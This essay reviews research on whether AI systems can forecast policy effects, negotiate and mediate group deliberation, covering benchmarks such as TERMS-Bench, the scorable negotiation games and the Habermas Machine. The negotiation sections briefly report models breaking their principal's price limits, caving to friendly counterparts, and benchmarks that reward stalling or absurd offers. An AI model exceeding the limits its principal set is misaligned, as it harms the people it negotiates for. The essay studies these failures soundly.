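Controlled experiments provide real causal effects to forecast. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before their studies, and scored the forecasts on results released after the models' training data ended. The models forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers, with small errors. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for a policy adviser, because the interventions were real and the models could not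 have read the results. But many economic interventions have small effects, so always guessing zero might also produce small errors. Effects from the same paper also tend to be correlated, so the effective sample size is much closer to 39 than to 3,068.

Most policies are never tested in an experiment, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) made such estimates for five policy changes affecting a crowdsourced fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model used activity before each change to project later activity without it. Language models and 12 people who knew the system then answered the same 40 questions about whether actual activity would be at least 20% above the projection, at least 20% below it, or in between. This is close to what a ministry would want to test, but the "correct" answers depend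 on the projection being accurate. Because all 40 questions concern just five policies, one unusual event could also affect many of the answers.

Accuracy on ordinary forecasts is a poor guide to accuracy about causal effects. In *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026) used supermarket sales to test models built for tables and time series, not chatbots. For breakfast cereals, the model TabPFN had a forecast error of 38% of sales, compared with 44% for an econometric method designed to isolate causes. But when the researchers raised a price by 10%, TabPFN predicted lower sales in only 79% of cases, while the econometric method always did.

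Shops may discount most when they expect strong demand, so a model can attribute some sales to the low price that would have happened anyway. In simulated markets with this problem, more data generally improved the forecasts but not the estimated effects of price. One kind of additional input reduced TabPFN's forecast error from 0.353 to 0.329 but roughly doubled its error about the price effect, from 0.094 to 0.193, which is worse than the 0.144 error from assuming that price had no effect. A buyer who compared the two versions only on forecast accuracy would therefore have chosen the one less suited to advising on prices.

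Language models that simulate survey respondents have a similar weakness. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries on 11 interventions to influence attitudes to climate change. Methods that reproduced people's answers about equally well differed much more in how well they predicted each intervention's effects. Making the answers more realistic sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate.

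The effects of new policies are also harder to forecast. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulators of data centres, power grids, traffic and water networks, where the exact effect of every change was known. It measured how much each model reduced the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. When a future change repeated an earlier one, models reduced the error by 48% to 85%. When the change went beyond anything in the history, results ranged from a 7% increase in error to a 50% reduction. Language models did best overall, led by Claude Opus 4.8, but they also did much worse on new changes. A ministry can therefore put more trust in a forecast about raising a tax to a level it has tried before than in one about raising it to a new high.

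### Why long-range skill is hard to test

ForecastBench's first ten-year forecasts will not resolve until 2034, too late to help anyone choose between today's models. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment would use an AI system with no knowledge of modern events. For example, researchers could train a model only on text from before 1930 and ask it about the following 30 years, which would allow long-range backtests without the usual leakage from training data. But much less text survives from that period, so the model would be weaker than a current one, and a poor result might reflect its lower general ability. Editors and archivists have also chosen which old texts to digitise, sometimes because of what happened later, so the selection could still leak some information about later events.

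Disguising events is an easier way to stop models from recalling them. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in five real news stories and shifted the dates. They call the disguised stories counterfactual worlds, although they don't test causal effects. The best of six models scored 75 out of 100, where a trivial forecast scores 50. A model may still recognise a famous story from its plot, especially if the events are distinctive.

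Researchers can also use short-term questions as proxies for long-range ones. Between May 2022 and October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute worked on sets of such questions about AI risk, chosen for how much their answers would change a long-range forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster by 2050 a 10% chance and a warning sign by 2028 a 20% chance. The disaster forecast will rise to 30% if the sign appears and fall to 5% if it doesn't. Learning whether it appears would improve the expected Brier score of the 2050 forecast from 0.09 to 0.08, so the question is worth asking. In 2028 researchers can score the 20% forecast, but they still can't score the 30% and 5% forecasts, which are themselves long-range conditional forecasts and contain most of what the forecaster claims to know.

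Long-range forecasts can be checked sooner in a game, where time runs faster. In FRI's study of game forecasts, *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability, and scored the whole range. More capable models gave better forecasts for turn 90 (correlation 0.67) but worse ones for turn 270 (−0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). Ordinary scoring misses this problem, because more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games.

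The reversal occurred where growth speeds up and may then stop. Stronger models detected the growth and set the top of their range far too high, while the bottom hardly moved. The same thing happened with simulated epidemics and with 1,339 measles seasons in American states, which the researchers had not selected by outcome. It did not happen with series that grew in a straight line before falling. One Claude Opus 4.6 forecast of Brazilian inflation included the possibility that a currency reform might end the crisis, but its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

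In most of these tests the models saw only unlabelled numbers, had little time to reason and could not search for news, so a good commercial tool might avoid the worst errors. Telling the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting made the stronger ones better again, but similar information did not help with hyperinflation. A ministry planning hospital capacity should at least ask for a tool's record on forecasting the full range of outcomes, as well as its record on yes-or-no questions.

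### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have tended to be too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. FRI's extrapolated dates for AI reaching parity with superforecasters were also slightly too late. Bastani and colleagues reported that in October 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected parity to take 10–15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take 1–2.

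Some experts reply that these misses amount to one mistake, because all AI abilities advance together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a year of fast progress, in which each of 20 milestones has an 80% chance of happening, and that in any other year each has a 2% chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give every milestone about a 10% chance. In a fast year, about 16 of the 20 would happen, and the forecaster would look badly wrong despite having made no mistake.

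This reply works well for one year of bad forecasts but much less well for several in a row. After the first surprise, a good forecaster should consider fast progress more likely and raise later forecasts. Repeated misses in the same direction suggest that forecasters adjusted too little. They may have relied too much on how often similar events had happened before, when the steady gains from larger models were a better guide.

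However, a list of failures can exaggerate the problem, because forecasts that were right or too optimistic are less memorable. For example, Metaculus's projection of when plain models could outperform its community of forecasters was too early. A fair test would score every AI question that forecasters answered, including those where progress was slower than they expected. The existing record mostly covers when AI systems will reach certain abilities, so it provides little evidence of whether forecasters can predict the effects of a law on AI.

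Trusting growth trends more would have improved forecasts of AI progress since 2022, but trusting them too much led to errors in forecasting the epidemics and the hyperinflations. It is hard to predict when growth will stop, and neither record shows that AI systems can do so.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* is more hopeful. It argues that a question such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may be more predictable in principle than a football match, because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, while a good enough understanding of AI and economics might nearly settle the question about jobs. But the answer also depends on decisions about laws and wars that nobody has made yet, and knowing that a question is predictable in principle does not help an official tell which forecaster understands enough to predict it.

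Officials can't easily correct for the bias by changing the prompt. FRI's experts told Astral Codex Ten that a model told to assume fast AI progress raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. An official could instead ask which policy would be best given superintelligence by 2030, but that question requires a conditional forecast, and the official would need a causal one.

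## Negotiation games with known payoffs

Negotiation teachers devised games with fixed payoffs for their students, and several teams of researchers have adapted the idea for language models.

### Scorable games

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) starts from a classroom exercise about a company that wants to build a sports complex. Six parties, including the company, a funder, an environmental group and a labour union, negotiate over five issues, such as how much ecological damage to allow and how much to compensate other cities. Each issue has three to five options, which gives 720 possible deals.

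Each party has a private table of points for the options, worth at most 100 in total, and a minimum score below which it should refuse. After 24 turns the company proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the company and the funder, which both have a veto. In the original game, 55 of the 720 deals meet this condition and 12 satisfy all six parties.

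A smaller game shows why the points matter. Suppose two countries share a river and disagree about who gets the summer water and who gets the electricity from a dam. The upstream country gives 80 points to the electricity and 20 to the water, and the downstream country does the reverse. If they split an issue evenly, each gets half its points for that issue. Neither should accept a total of less than 45 points.

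| Deal | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 |
| Downstream gets the water, upstream the electricity | 80 | 80 |
| Upstream gets the water, downstream the electricity | 20 | 20 |
| Halfway on water, upstream gets the electricity | 90 | 40 |
| Downstream gets the water, halfway on electricity | 40 | 90 |

Of the nine possible deals, only the first two in the table are acceptable to both countries. Trading one issue for the other gives each country 30 points more than meeting halfway on both, even though the halfway deal looks fair. The countries' combined surplus over their minimum scores is 10 points with the halfway deal and 70 with the trade. A test that only counts agreements would give both deals full marks.

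Abdelnabi and colleagues mainly measured how often models reached a deal. GPT-4, then the strongest model, reached a successful deal in 81% of games and a unanimous one in 33%, compared with 20% and 8% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on how the prompt told it to reason before each turn.

They also tested games with greedy or sabotaging parties. When they told one party to maximise its own score, GPT-4's success rate fell to 57%, or to 27% if that party was the company. Another version had a saboteur who gained most if the talks failed. Success fell to 63% when the saboteur chose its own victim and to 58% when the researchers named one, and the named victim ended up with a lower score. These variants are relevant because an AI system sent to bargain may face uncooperative counterparts.

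### What two replications found

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, February 2025) tested whether the parties needed to talk. The company's agent read the rules and proposed a deal on its own. With GPT-4o mini, this succeeded in nine games out of ten, compared with eight out of ten when all six parties negotiated.

The rules reveal most of what the company needs to know. An environmental group will obviously oppose permanent damage, and other cities will want compensation. The other parties don't vote, because the program counts them as accepting any deal that reaches their minimum. The company's agent therefore only has to guess a reasonable compromise. García and colleagues concluded that the benchmark does not measure communication or negotiation. Discussion may still have helped with reaching unanimity. Qwen 2.5 32B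 satisfied all six parties in three of ten games with discussion and never did so alone, but this is very little evidence.

They also found that in three of the four games, parties have little to gain together once they reach an acceptable deal, because between 76% and 82% of the acceptable deals were already Pareto-efficient. In the fourth game, only 34 of 89 were. Parties in that game can often still find better trades like the one over the river, but the success rate doesn't measure whether they do.

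Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, asked whether the benchmark can rank models. They ran three models on all the games, 20 times each. They also wrote a simple program in which the parties take turns adjusting the deal. Each party changes one issue at a time, in random order, until the deal meets its own minimum. The table gives the percentage of successful final deals.

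| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| Game 1 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| Game 2 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| Game 3 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

The models' ranking changes from game to game. Some of this is probably luck, since 11 successes in 20 games are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. But luck can't explain Mistral-Small's fall from 80% to 0%. The simple program did better than GPT-4o mini in every game. It also reached more unanimous deals than GPT-4 had in the original study, although in game 3 the difference was only one point. The program can't persuade anyone or infer what anyone wants, so a model that only matches its results hasn't shown that it can do either.

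The choice of prompt can also make a comparison unfair. Pollo and colleagues tried 16 combinations of reasoning steps, and GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried different prompts for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but tested the other five models only with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4. This may have exaggerated GPT-4's lead over those five.

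The original study also reported that weaker models often revealed their secret scores. Pollo and colleagues traced most of the leaks in their own runs to formatting errors. A model was supposed to mark which part of its answer was public, and if it left out the marker, the program sent the model's private notes to everyone. This is a real fault in a tool, but it is easy to fix and is a different problem from being unable to keep a secret in a negotiation.

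The replication confirmed that models told to be greedy get more for themselves, but the effect on the group was less consistent. With GPT-4o mini, adding a saboteur raised the success rate from 55% to 90%. Chance may explain part of the rise, since each setting had only 20 games, but a measure of good negotiation shouldn't improve when someone tries to wreck the talks. One possible explanation, suggested by García's result, is that the company's agent largely ignores what the others say.

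### Commitments that cannot be undone

Only the final deal counts in these games. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that many real agreements instead develop through a series of small deals, each binding the parties to particular actions. They interviewed humanitarian negotiators and built some of their games from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise.

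In each turn, one player picks a partner and proposes that the two of them commit to certain actions. If the partner accepts, neither can withdraw. Each goal requires a set of commitments, and players may value the same goal differently or want to prevent it. Some goals give credit for partial progress, while others give it only for completion. Players receive their payoffs only at the end.

Suppose three countries could each build one section of a flood barrier. A section costs its builder 2, and the finished barrier is worth 9 to every country. If each section provides a third of the benefit, two countries that agree to build immediately gain 6 − 2 = 4 each. If the barrier is useless until all three sections are finished, the two countries each lose 2 until the third joins. A negotiator who considers only the immediate payoff will refuse this second deal, and each country will miss a gain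 of 7. A negotiator who accepts it runs the risk that the third country, knowing the first two can't back out, may demand something extra for joining.

Benac and colleagues compared several methods of judging how much an unfinished set of commitments is worth. One considers only the immediate payoff, another assumes that everything a player wants will happen eventually, and a third assumes that others will carry out credible threats. They also tried two methods that learn by playing. No method was best in every kind of game, so a ranking from one kind may not hold in another. The methods were planning and learning programs, and every player knew everyone else's preferences, so the results don't show how well a language model would do.

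Their main score also needs careful interpretation, because it adds up the players' gains compared with what they would have got without negotiating. A total gain of 10 could mean that two countries gained 5 each, or that one gained 15 while the other lost 5.

### A counterpart with known rules

When language models negotiate with each other, a bad result may be the fault of either side. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) replaces the counterpart with a program whose rules the researchers wrote. The model being tested plays the buyer or seller of a single item and is given only its own reservation value. The program has a hidden type, made up of its reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Because the researchers know the type and the rules, they can work out what the model should have believed and offered.

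A programmed seller makes its next offer by moving part of the way towards its reservation value:

new price = old price − λ × (old price − reservation value) + noise

With a reservation value of 60, an opening price of 100 and λ = 0.25, the program would ask for 90 next and then 82.5, ignoring the noise. Urgency and a conciliatory stance increase λ, an aggressive stance reduces it, and the model's recent concessions also affect it. After choosing its move, the program picks a tone, and GPT-5.2 writes a matching message, which never changes the price.

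The counterpart program has six versions. Four differ in how much the tone reveals about the program's stance and how strongly the program reacts to the model's offers. Another has noisy prices, and the last bargains aggressively. Each model takes part in 1,800 negotiations. In a third of them, no price suits both sides, and in another third, the counterpart is in more of a hurry than usual.

The main measure is the share of the available surplus that the model wins, averaged over the 1,200 negotiations where a deal is possible. A failure to agree counts as zero, so

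surplus share = deal rate × average share won in completed deals.

A separate measure counts deals made when no price suits both sides. In every round, the model also states what it believes about the counterpart. The belief error averages its mistakes about the counterpart's reservation value, urgency and stance, so lower is better. Another measure counts the negotiations in which a model breaks a serious rule by going outside the permitted price range, offering a price beyond its own limit, or making an invalid move.

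### Similar deal rates, different surplus

The table gives the results for all 13 models and for the best of three fixed rules, which concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. The surplus shares have margins of error of about 1.5 points.

| Negotiator | Deal rate (%) | Surplus share (%) | Share per deal (%) | Belief error | Rule broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 0.222 | 0 |
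| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 68.6 | 72.1 | 0.218 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 0.229 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 0.260 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 0.271 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5 | 61.8 | 63.3 | 0.228 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 0.237 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1 | 60.1 | 60.6 | 0.212 | 1.5 |
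| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 0.236 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 0.242 | 0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 0.247 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2 | 18.9 | 36.3 | 0.251 | 0 |
| Fixed rule, 30% | 99.9 | 38.7 | 38.7 | – | 0 |

Every model closed at least 95% of the possible deals except GPT-4o mini, an old model included for comparison. Doubao had the highest deal rate, at 99.9%, but on a sale with a surplus of 40 it would win about 21 on average, compared with about 28 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the twelve newer models, the deal rate and the surplus share have a correlation of about −0.4. With so few models, that is too weak to mean much, but it gives no reason to treat a high deal rate as a sign of skill.

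The fixed rule is further evidence of this. It closed as many deals as Doubao without understanding anything, but won much less. The other two rules, which concede 10% and 1% of the remaining distance, won even less per deal, so stubbornness alone doesn't work against this program. All three rules beat GPT-4o mini.

Zhang and colleagues also measured performance in money. In 192 simulated purchases for resale, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best fixed rule earned $48,776. In a longer test, seven models started with $100 and paid running costs, including a charge for every round of talks. GPT-5.5 finished with $380 on average and Grok 4.20 with $110, although their surplus shares were almost the same. One of Grok's four sessions ended in bankruptcy, but even if that session finished at zero, the other three averaged only about $150. Four sessions are too few to show that Grok would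 usually do worse. Still, a small difference in single deals can grow when the profit from one deal funds the next, and the surplus share doesn't account for how long the talks take.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Wrong beliefs about the counterpart may lead to poor deals, but the models with more accurate beliefs did not always get a larger share of the surplus. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs and got only a middling share, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose beliefs were the least accurate. The newer models' beliefs also did not become more accurate over ten rounds, despite the additional evidence. This may be because easy counterparts settle early, leaving the harder ones for later rounds. The measure also relies on the beliefs a model reports, which may not be what guides its offers.

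All 13 models won a smaller share of the surplus when the counterpart's tone revealed its hidden stance, even though this information should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that models concede too much to warm messages and react badly to pressure. If so, a counterpart could get a better price just by being friendly.

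Researchers replayed negotiations with extra information to separate the effects of bad beliefs from those of bad offers. They gave the model the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type in one run and the actual type in another. They then compared the results with those of a reference player that follows the best possible strategy against the counterpart program. Suppose a model wins 28 on its own, 29 with the correct probabilities and 34 with the actual type, while the reference player wins 36. The model's original shortfall of 8 consists of 1 from poor inference, 5 from remaining uncertainty about the type, and 2 from poor use of the information.

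For GPT-4o mini, 98% of the gap came from poor use of information. It bargained badly even when it knew whom it was facing. For Claude Opus 4.6, inference accounted for 18% of the gap, uncertainty for 53% and poor use for 29%. For Claude Opus 4.7, inference accounted for 1% and uncertainty for 130%, meaning that once the model knew its opponent's true type, it beat the reference player, which has to work from probabilities. The uncertainty share therefore partly reflects information that even a perfect negotiator would lack, so a developer shouldn't treat all of it as a fault to repair.

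A principal would worry more about a model breaking its instructions than about a slightly poor price. The 13 models together made just one deal in 7,800 negotiations where no price suited both sides, but this is partly because the programmed counterpart held to its limit. If a model is buying with a limit of 50 and the seller won't go below 60, an offer of 55 breaks the model's instructions, but the seller refuses it. GLM-5.1, which won the most per deal, went beyond its own limit in some of the 7,800 negotiations. A model can also get a perfect score here by haggling until time runs out, without noticing that agreement is impossible.

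### Economic scores and human judgement

Surplus share assumes that a buyer wants only a low price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked whether people agree. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine kinds of market, including monopolies, sellers with a bad reputation and sales where either side may lie about quality. Their score for the buyer, MERIT, has three parts:

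MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

CS is the buyer's share of the surplus. NP is how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's first offer, as a fraction of the gap between that offer and the seller's cost. AR measures how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted, by comparing numerical representations of their descriptions.

The researchers showed pairs of negotiations to 180 people recruited online, asked which was better, and chose MERIT's weights to fit the answers. MERIT predicted people's choices with a score (AUC) of 0.80, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 for profit alone. An economic score therefore matches human judgement to some extent, and matches it better when it accounts for what the buyer wanted.

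The improvement probably comes mostly from that last part. If two negotiations have the same item, limits and first offer, CS and NP both rise as the price falls, so MERIT and profit always rank them the same way. The rankings can differ only when something besides the price differs, such as the item.

The measure of similarity is crude, however. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 500 for a camera that costs the seller 300, and the seller first asks for 550. Buying it for 400 gives a MERIT score of 2.14. If the buyer pays 370 for a different camera with the same limit, cost and first asking price, and the program rates the two cameras 0.8 similar, the score is higher, at 2.18. But a buyer who needed the first camera for its lens might reasonably prefer the first deal.

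The survey respondents were also bystanders with no money at stake, and they may judge a conversation differently from someone bound by the deal. A ministry would care about its own priorities, and perhaps about whether the other side will want to deal with it again, but MERIT scores only the buyer.

Deal rates were misleading here too. Among the older models that Oh and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo closed the most deals, 88.5%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average MERIT score while closing 80.3%. Some models also bargained in ways people rarely do. One buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then returned to $480.

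### What a programmed counterpart leaves out

The control that lets Zhang and colleagues explain a failure also limits what their test can measure. Their program responds to the model's prices but not to its words, so the result would be the same whether the model gave good reasons, built trust, made a convincing threat or insulted the seller. The program also can't walk away in the early rounds, and after that it does so only if the model's latest offer is beyond the program's limit. Training a model against the program could therefore teach it to open with absurd offers, which might lead a real supplier to end the talks.

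To check whether their results depended on invented prices, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for eleven models with price histories of 831 products sold on Amazon. The ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). But the counterpart followed the same rules, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold against people. The researchers call for human studies and for negotiations with more than one issue.

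None of these four benchmarks is a good test of whether AI systems can find trades across issues, and this gap may matter as much as the absence of people. If two governments both used Claude Opus 4.6 to bargain over a price, they couldn't both win 69% of the surplus. They would most need help finding deals like the trade of water for electricity. TERMS-Bench has no second issue to trade. The scorable games have several, but they reveal much of what each party wants and reward any acceptable deal. Benac's players already know one another's preferences, and AgoraBench doesn't measure how well the seller does.

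A ministry could still use a programmed counterpart to rule tools out. A model that exceeds its principal's limit against a simple program, or gives up money because of a friendly message, is unlikely to be safer with a skilled human negotiator. Passing doesn't show that a model can handle people, which requires a test against human negotiators.

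## The Habermas Machine: writing statements a group will endorse

Nobody can write a payoff table for a group that disagrees about asylum policy, so tests of AI facilitators usually rely on what the members think of the result. The best-known test, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), evaluated the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group to endorse. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public discussion. It used Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated in 2024, so the results don't show what a system with a current model could do.

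### How the system produces a statement

Groups typically had five members, who had no contact with one another. Each had five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure then had five steps:

1. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
2. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
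3. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The program repeats this until it has several winners.
4. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The program uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.

Finally, members choose between the original winner and the revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that each simulated election had 16 drafts and that members ranked four winners.

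The voting rule is the Schulze method, under which identical drafts can't split the vote. A draft wins if it would beat every other draft in a head-to-head majority vote, and a further rule settles cases where no draft does.

The simulated election contributed most to members' endorsement, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), an essay by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Habermas Machine. But holding the election among more drafts may not help. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports no clear improvement from using 50 drafts instead of 1 in a version built on a small open model, though language models rather than people scored the statements.

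### The comparison with human mediators

The experiments had 5,734 participants, all living in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The other five saw one statement from the mediator and one from the system, and they preferred the system's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the system's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length (126 words on average, compared with 105).

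The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. They also worked without a round of criticism, while a professional would normally question the members and revise the text. The system could choose from many drafts by predicting which ones members would like. The result therefore shows that the system was slightly better than a motivated amateur at turning five paragraphs into one. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on its speed, fairness and potential scale than on beating people.

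A round of criticism might have helped the mediators a lot, because it helped the system. In three larger samples, between 64% and 68% of members preferred the revised statement to the original. To check that members weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rate statements from two versions of the system, only one of which was given the criticisms. The groups preferred that version's statements.

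### Division and minority views

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after deliberation. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40, so the rise is equivalent to a net one person changing sides in every five groups. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

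Agreement did not change in 75 further groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Groups did seem to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a shared text, whoever writes it. But members of the control groups couldn't reply to each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system works better than an ordinary discussion.

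To measure how much weight the statements gave minority views, the researchers used a program that places each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". If the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The original statements gave the minority that weight on average, which matched its average share of the group, 29%. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because the minority had more to criticise.

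This is encouraging, but a statement's position on a line doesn't show whether it includes a particular objection. For example, a statement could lean towards people who want to save a meadow without mentioning their worry about flooding. The members' own views also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Among groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20–26%.

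In spring 2023 the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. Endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments, and agreement rose again. On five of the nine questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups.

| Position | Support before (%) | Support after (%) |
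|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 |

Only the shifts on prisons and asylum were statistically strong, and views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between slanted statements and these shifts, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the statements had some influence. The assembly had no expert testimony, unlike real ones, and the system does not check facts, so the shifts don't show that members became better informed.

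### What endorsement measures

The explainer *habermas machine* notes that Tessler and colleagues measured consensus because they see common ground as a precursor to collective action. But the voting rule can favour a statement too vague to act on, like the earlier one about the bypass. Suppose five people have three drafts: "build the road", "keep the meadow" and "we need both good roads and green space". Two people want the road, two want the meadow, and all four rank the vague draft second. The fifth ranks it first. The vague draft beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the Schulze method picks it, although only one person likes it best.

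Some evidence suggests that this was not a serious problem in the experiments. A separate panel of 155 people rated the system's statements as clearer and more informative than the mediators'. But the mediators' statements may have been vague too, and even the 2026 essay warns that optimising for endorsement in larger groups could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

Members may also endorse a statement for different reasons. Some may agree with it, while others think it fairly describes a remaining disagreement. Both kinds of endorsement are useful, but a town council needs to know which kind it has. One could check by showing the statement to outsiders and asking which decision it supports. If they can't tell, high endorsement shows only that the members accept the wording.

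### Giving minorities a veto

The election step can also let a majority choose a statement that everyone else hates. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that produces 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze method selects it. This could happen in a particular group despite the finding that minorities had a fair weight on average.

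They propose giving each coalition a veto in proportion to its size. In a group of n people, a coalition of t people can block a statement if there is a set of alternatives that they all prefer to it, and this set makes up more than

1 − t/n

of all the possible statements. With five people and 16 drafts, one person could block any of her three least favourite drafts. Two people could block a draft if there were ten others that both preferred. If the rule covered only the four statements that members actually rank, one person could block nothing, so the protection depends on having many drafts.

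Nobody can rank every possible statement, so the method uses samples of statements and voters, which leaves a margin of error. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many samples. In tests with preferences that ChatGPT invented for different personas, the Schulze method could pick statements that fell well short of the guarantee. Statements that a language model wrote directly as common ground did well, but only when the model was suited to the population. The sampling method still needs testing with real groups. It may also make vague statements more likely to win, since people rarely rank those last.

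### One idea of deliberation

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design treats agreement as the required end of a discussion. In his reading, Habermas thought that people must be open to agreement in order to argue honestly, not that they had to reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a similar objection by Volpe. Palomo Hernández adds that participants only write opinions and rate texts in private, and never have to justify themselves to one another.

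He is right that the procedure always produces a winning statement, so a group can't finish by declaring its positions irreconcilable. But the statement can include that disagreement, and Tessler and colleagues give the example "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" in their 2026 essay. He also claims that the system follows a utilitarian idea of fairness. This fits the 2022 predecessor, which maximised average expected agreement, better than the 2024 version, which uses ranked voting. His point about exchanging reasons is harder to answer, because the experiments didn't compare the system with people arguing face to face.

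The 2026 essay accepts several of these limits. Private mediation protects people from social pressure, but it may not build the trust and empathy needed to carry out an agreement. The essay describes the system's statements as proposals for people to approve or reject, not as binding policy. It also leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if the result mattered, since someone could exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement towards it. The reward model may also predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes. The essay suggests letting members see and correct their predicted rankings.

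The researchers tested groups of at most five people. For 1,000 residents, the essay proposes 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten tables, then combine the ten resulting statements. This would be easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions, but the seating could change the final statement. If 200 residents who share a view sat two to a table, they would be a minority at every table and their view could disappear in the first round, but if they filled 20 tables, it would reach the second round. *Habermolt* (2026), a follow-up system, lets each participant's AI representative propose a statement when it judges that an important position is missing.

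### Scoring summaries without people

A group of five can vote on every draft, but a public consultation may receive thousands of comments, and asking people to rate every summary from every model would be expensive. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether a program could do the rating. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping and tariffs. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on how well it represented them, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

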